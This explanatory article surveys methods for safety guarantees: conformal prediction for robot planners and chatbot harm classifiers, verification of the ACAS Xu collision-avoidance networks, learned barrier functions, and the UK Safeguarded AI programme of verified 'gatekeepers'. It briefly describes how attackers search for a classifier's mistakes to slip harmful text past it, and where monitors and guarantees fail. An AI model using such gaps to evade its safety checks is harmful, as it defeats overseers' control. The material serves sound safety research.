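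With n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, no finite radius gives the guarantee, so a miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples. The guarantee still holds with a poor predictor, but its errors are larger, so the robot has to keep further away.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition.

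*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should switch from its task policy to a fallback controller. A diffusion policy proposes a short series of movements. A world model, a network that predicts the consequences of those movements, then estimates the probability of spilling a bottle at each step. If the highest probability reaches a threshold ε, the fallback controller takes over.

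The network's probabilities may be badly wrong, so the threshold ε has to come from data. With 19 recorded movements that ended in a spill, a designer could set ε to the second-lowest of their scores. The next movement that would cause a spill then has at least a 90% chance of triggering the fallback. The remaining risk of up to 10% applies only to movements that would cause a spill, not to every movement the robot carries out. If one proposal in a hundred would cause a spill, at most about one in a thousand would both cause a spill and pass the check. The calibration doesn't limit how often the fallback interrupts harmless movements.

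### An average over cases

The 90% in the pedestrian example is an average over all pedestrians. If 95% of them walk steadily and the robot handles all of these correctly, it could fail with every one of the other 5%, perhaps children who run, and still exceed its target.

The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and the largest error as the radius, the miss rate averages 1%, but it is above 1% for 37% of calibration sets. A designer who wants 95% confidence that this particular robot's miss rate is below 1% needs 299 examples, about the same as the number of clean trials in the earlier calculation.

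In Kim and colleagues' framework, every accepted output gets the same probability, whether it answers a question about cooking or one about explosives. The program calculates the probability for each output, but the result depends only on the label.

Choosing among several candidates can also change the average. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 replies to each of 100 prompts. For 90 prompts, all 16 replies are harmless and the classifier accepts them. For each of the other ten, it accepts only one reply, which is harmful. Of the 1,450 accepted replies, 10 are harmful, or 0.7%. But the chatbot sends one accepted reply per prompt, so 10% of the replies users receive are harmful. The test data therefore need to represent the replies that users receive.

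Risks also add up over time. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each action, a run of 1,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one violation if the violations are independent. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation regardless of its severity, so a slightly rude reply and a recipe for a poison count equally.

Calibrating separately for each group, such as adults and children, gives a guarantee for each group, but every group needs its own 299 examples. The method lacks the data to do the same for single cases, since most prompts and traffic scenes never occur twice. A bound for each case needs extra assumptions about how cases resemble each other.

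*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes a system that considers many theories of how the world works, weights them by their prior plausibility and how well they fit the data, and declines an action if its probability of causing harm may be too high. The developer doesn't have to write down the safety constraint, but the result depends on giving the true theory enough weight from the start.

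### When deployment differs from the test data

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that the cases a system meets in use may not resemble its test data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota, 2026) studies robots that use conformal prediction inside MPC. According to the paper, the safety guarantees hold only while deployment matches training, and "collapse" once the distribution shifts.

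*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows that changing the settings used to run a language model can also break the calibration, even if users keep asking the same kinds of questions. It recommends treating these settings as part of the experiment. A developer who changes them would then have to calibrate again.

Attackers are harder to guard against, because they look for the classifier's mistakes instead of meeting them at random. As with InferenceGuard's cost model, enough attempts will probably get some harmful text past the classifier, and a search that learns from each failure may succeed much sooner. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike the test data may threaten their guarantee, and suggest adding new attacks to the internal test data and updating the prior. In the chatbot example, raising the prior from 10% to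 50% pushes the estimated risk past the 1% limit. To get back under the limit, the classifier would have to be stricter, which would also reject more harmless replies.

A system can also cause the shift itself. In the robot test, the internal test data came from agents that the researchers then trained further, and the new agents may visit different places. The labels can become outdated too, because whether an action leads to a collision within 60 steps depends on what the agent does next. Pedestrians may walk differently around a robot that has become more cautious. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this kind of shift by combining repeated policy updates with a form of conformal prediction designed to withstand adversarial changes.

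If the designer can bound the size of the shift, a larger safety margin restores the guarantee. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that assumes a maximum distance between the calibration and deployment distributions and enlarges the prediction sets to match. The method then checks the worst trajectory in the enlarged set against a temporal logic rule and overrides the controller if that trajectory breaks the rule.

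In the pedestrian example, suppose no event's probability can change by more than 5 percentage points between calibration and use. To keep 90% coverage after the shift, the designer has to calibrate for 95%. With 19 examples, this means using the largest error, so the radius grows from 42 to 60 cm and the robot has to avoid twice the area. If the shift could be 6 points, 19 examples would be too few to give any finite radius. The calibration data cannot show how large the shift will be, so someone has to justify the assumed limit in another way.

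Rahaman and colleagues try to avoid such large margins by using a diffusion model to generate examples of how the environment might behave under the new conditions. They apply a robust form of conformal prediction to allow for differences between these examples and reality. They report safe planning under several kinds of shift in a simulator of moving agents. The extra margin has to cover only the diffusion model's errors, but someone still has to bound those errors for conditions that nobody has observed.

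In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different correction, called adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the margin during use. With a target miss rate of 10%, each miss might lower the working miss rate α by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the margin, and each success might raise α by 0.1 points. Since α stays within a limited range, these changes must balance in the long run, which gives nine successes for every miss, the target rate, without any assumption about how the data shift. But the method needs feedback soon after each prediction, and it widens the margin only after a miss, so it suits frequent, minor errors better than collisions.

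## Proving a network's behaviour in advance: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Aircraft designers need to know before take-off how a collision-avoidance controller will behave. Verification proves that a constraint holds for every case in a stated class, rather than estimating how often it fails in a sample. Researchers have tested verification for years on the neural networks in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

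### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

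Engineers computed the original policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. A program gives each final state a penalty, with a very high one for a collision. For each state one step earlier, it gives every advisory a score, which is the expected penalty if the best choices are made afterwards. Repeating this for earlier steps produces a table with a score for each advisory in each state, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

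The table took up 2 gigabytes, too much for the avionics of the time, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. They used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as input. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes, and in simulation they performed as well as the table.

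A program can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives answers for all the points between those entries, and any of those answers could be wrong. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that these cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network. Even if every simulation had succeeded, the statistical upper bound on the failure rate would be about two per million encounters, and it would apply only to encounters like the simulated ones.

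### How a verifier works

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of the previous layer's outputs and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If x is positive, the unit is active and outputs x; otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero.

If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear programming could check it. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues show that checking such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

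A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the stated range for which the network breaks the property. If it can show that there is none, the property holds for every input in that range. Many current tools combine three operations:

1. **Search.** The program starts from a few inputs and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds one, running the network confirms it.
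2. **Bound.** The program computes limits on each layer's outputs from the limits on the layer before. If the final limits exclude a violation, it has proved the property.
3. **Split.** If the limits are too loose, the program divides the problem into cases, such as one unit being active or inactive, and computes new limits for each case.

The simplest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. For x between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. But interval arithmetic ignores that both terms come from the same x and treats each as a separate number between 0 and 1, so it gives a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or −1 to 1. In a network, thousands of quantities share the same inputs, and the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

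Better methods keep each quantity as a function of x. Between 0 and 1 the unit is always active, so the expression becomes x − x, which is 0. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the program doesn't know whether the unit is active, but it can enclose ReLU(x) between two straight lines:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any α from 0 to 1.

The difference is then at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value of this is 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = ½ it is ½, and by symmetry the lower bound is −½. Splitting on the sign of x shows that the difference is exactly 0, because it is x − x when x is positive and 0 − 0 when x is negative.

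α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, optimises slopes such as α for all the uncertain units together, and splits cases when that isn't enough.

Reluplex, the 2017 tool, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It allows a unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and repairs these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units often determined the state of all the others.

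### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. The table gives the total running times.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
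| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
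| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Three further checks of consistent behaviour | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 of these 171 combinations of property and network, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The slowest proof for a single network took 50 hours.

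The 35 counterexamples to the second property turned out to be acceptable, and they usefully revealed a mistake in the property itself. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

The counterexample to the "weak left" property exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the original table on that input. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining will address it.

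### A correct answer is not yet a safe flight

Each of the ten properties describes a single evaluation of a single network. A proof that the network always advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead doesn't show that the aircraft will turn in time, or that the next advisory won't undo the turn. Whether the aircraft avoids a collision depends on the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and the new path changes the next input.

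Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the loop was safe by checking whether any encounter that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet could end in a collision. They defined a collision as a loss of vertical separation with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

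Their method rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before they reach the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run it on each one without analysing its layers. The program works backwards from the collisions:

1. It divides all collision states into small cells. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each cell, it computes the exact set of states that could have led there one second earlier.
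3. It runs the networks on the grid points in that set and keeps those where they would have given the required advisory.
4. It repeats this, one second at a time. If no states are left, that collision cannot happen. If it reaches a state outside the system's range, it has found a path to a collision.

The program usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, a faster intruder was coming up from behind, and the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

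Random simulation rarely finds these collisions. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, it took about 21 million encounters to find one. Across 300 million simulations, no collision involved an ACAS Xu aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

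Bak and Tran did prove safety for a narrower range, with the ACAS Xu aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the version with rounding, so an aircraft would have to use that version to benefit from it. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say a standard extension could cover the time between checks.

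### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. The annual competition still uses the ACAS Xu networks, but it now allows 116 seconds for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets, with 3,373 questions in total.

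α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of these questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples and only 544 proofs. A simple search therefore finds most of the known violations, and the more elaborate methods matter mainly for showing that there are none.

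A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the competition has 138 million, but some of the questions about the large one concern a change to a single pixel, so there is very little to check. Architecture also matters. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the questions allow each pixel to change by no more than 1/255 of its range.

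Some networks are trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, but α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 5% of 60,000 questions about them within 1,000 seconds each. The most accurate of the six classified 85% of unaltered images correctly, and for 60% of images it was proved to remain correct under small changes. Ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on the same unaltered images, so making the networks easier to verify reduced their accuracy.

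One set of verification problems is closely related to chatbot safety because its networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But the verified part has only about 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input, which a separate, unverified language model computes from the sentence. The proof covers a box around the numbers for known rewordings, and a new rewording might fall outside it.

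Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding is another difficulty, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network uses approximate numbers. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the tool.

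The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

### Proving a learned barrier function

The barrier functions in AEGIS came from geometry, so their formula was known. For more complicated machines, designers can train a network to act as the barrier function. The proof then has to establish two properties:

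- Every state that the network classifies as safe is in the allowed set.
- From every such state, the controller keeps the system among the states that the network classifies as safe.

A cart that brakes at 2 m/s² shows why both properties matter. It needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, which is 0, 1, 4 and 9 m at 0, 2, 4 and 6 m/s. Suppose a network has learned these four values exactly and connects them with straight lines, as ReLU networks do. The lines lie above the true curve between these points, so the cart can stop in time from every state the network classifies as safe, and the first property holds.

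The second fails for a cart 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s, which is just inside the network's safe set. After half a second of full braking, the cart is 2.25 m away at 3 m/s. That is exactly enough room to stop, but the network's line requires 2.5 m, so the cart has left the set. A filter that relied on this network would have no available action that met its condition.

To satisfy the second property, each line has to be as steep as the true curve at the line's upper end. The required distances then become 0, 2, 6 and 12 m, so at 4 m/s the cart must stay 6 m away instead of 4 m. Using a new line every 0.5 m/s lowers this to 4.5 m, but makes the barrier function harder to verify because the network then has four times as many pieces.

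The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, called cersyve, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combines the learned barrier function, the controller and the system's dynamics in one network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the verifier must prove both properties over the entire bounded state space. The time limit averages about 90 seconds per problem.

A related set of questions concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, and allows about 27 seconds for each question. Its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network because current tools handle ReLU units more easily than trigonometric functions. A proof therefore applies to that approximation, and someone still has to bound the approximation's error before the result covers a real quadrotor.

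### Demanding proofs from general AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general, in a paper called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of them was Clark Barrett, who had helped to design Reluplex. They argued that such a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world
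- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

In Bak and Tran's study, the world model was a set of equations for two aircraft, the specification was the 500-foot limit, and the verifier was the backward search.

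For a general AI system, the world model is the obvious difficulty. Bak and Tran had to assume that the intruder never turns, while a model of an AI system that gives advice or negotiates contracts would have to include the people who respond to it. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs a British research programme on these methods. Her revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, responds that a model can include uncertainty, even when nobody can assign it a probability. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, which works if it detects a mismatch early enough for a fallback to help.

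Specifications are hard to write even for narrow systems, as the faulty ACAS Xu property showed, and nobody has a formula for harm in general. Ammann proposes specifications for particular applications, such as a limit on how much an action may raise the probability of a bad outcome compared with doing nothing. She also wants tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in their specifications. She notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine these more carefully.

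A third objection is scale. Vision transformers of 76,000 parameters are hard to verify, and large language models have millions of times as many. The best reply is to leave the large model unverified and check what it produces. A language model could write a controller and a certificate, such as a barrier function, that shows the controller is safe. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, and the check doesn't depend on how the model found it. SOTERIA similarly verifies an agent's plan before the agent acts.

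This reply seems right for software and control systems, where a precise specification is possible. It applies much less to a chatbot's medical advice or an agent's emails, so accepting it means giving up part of the original aim of covering AI systems in general.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research in the UK. Dalrymple launched the programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs before anyone acts on them.

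The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

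The political aim changed too. Ammann wrote in a May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Proof techniques alone could not have replaced such an agreement, because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose developers use it.

The programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its latest call for proposals, open until 1 July 2026, sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and teams to attack them. Dalrymple had suggested one candidate, a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such software has an exact specification, and its behaviour depends much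 less on a model of the physical world. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.
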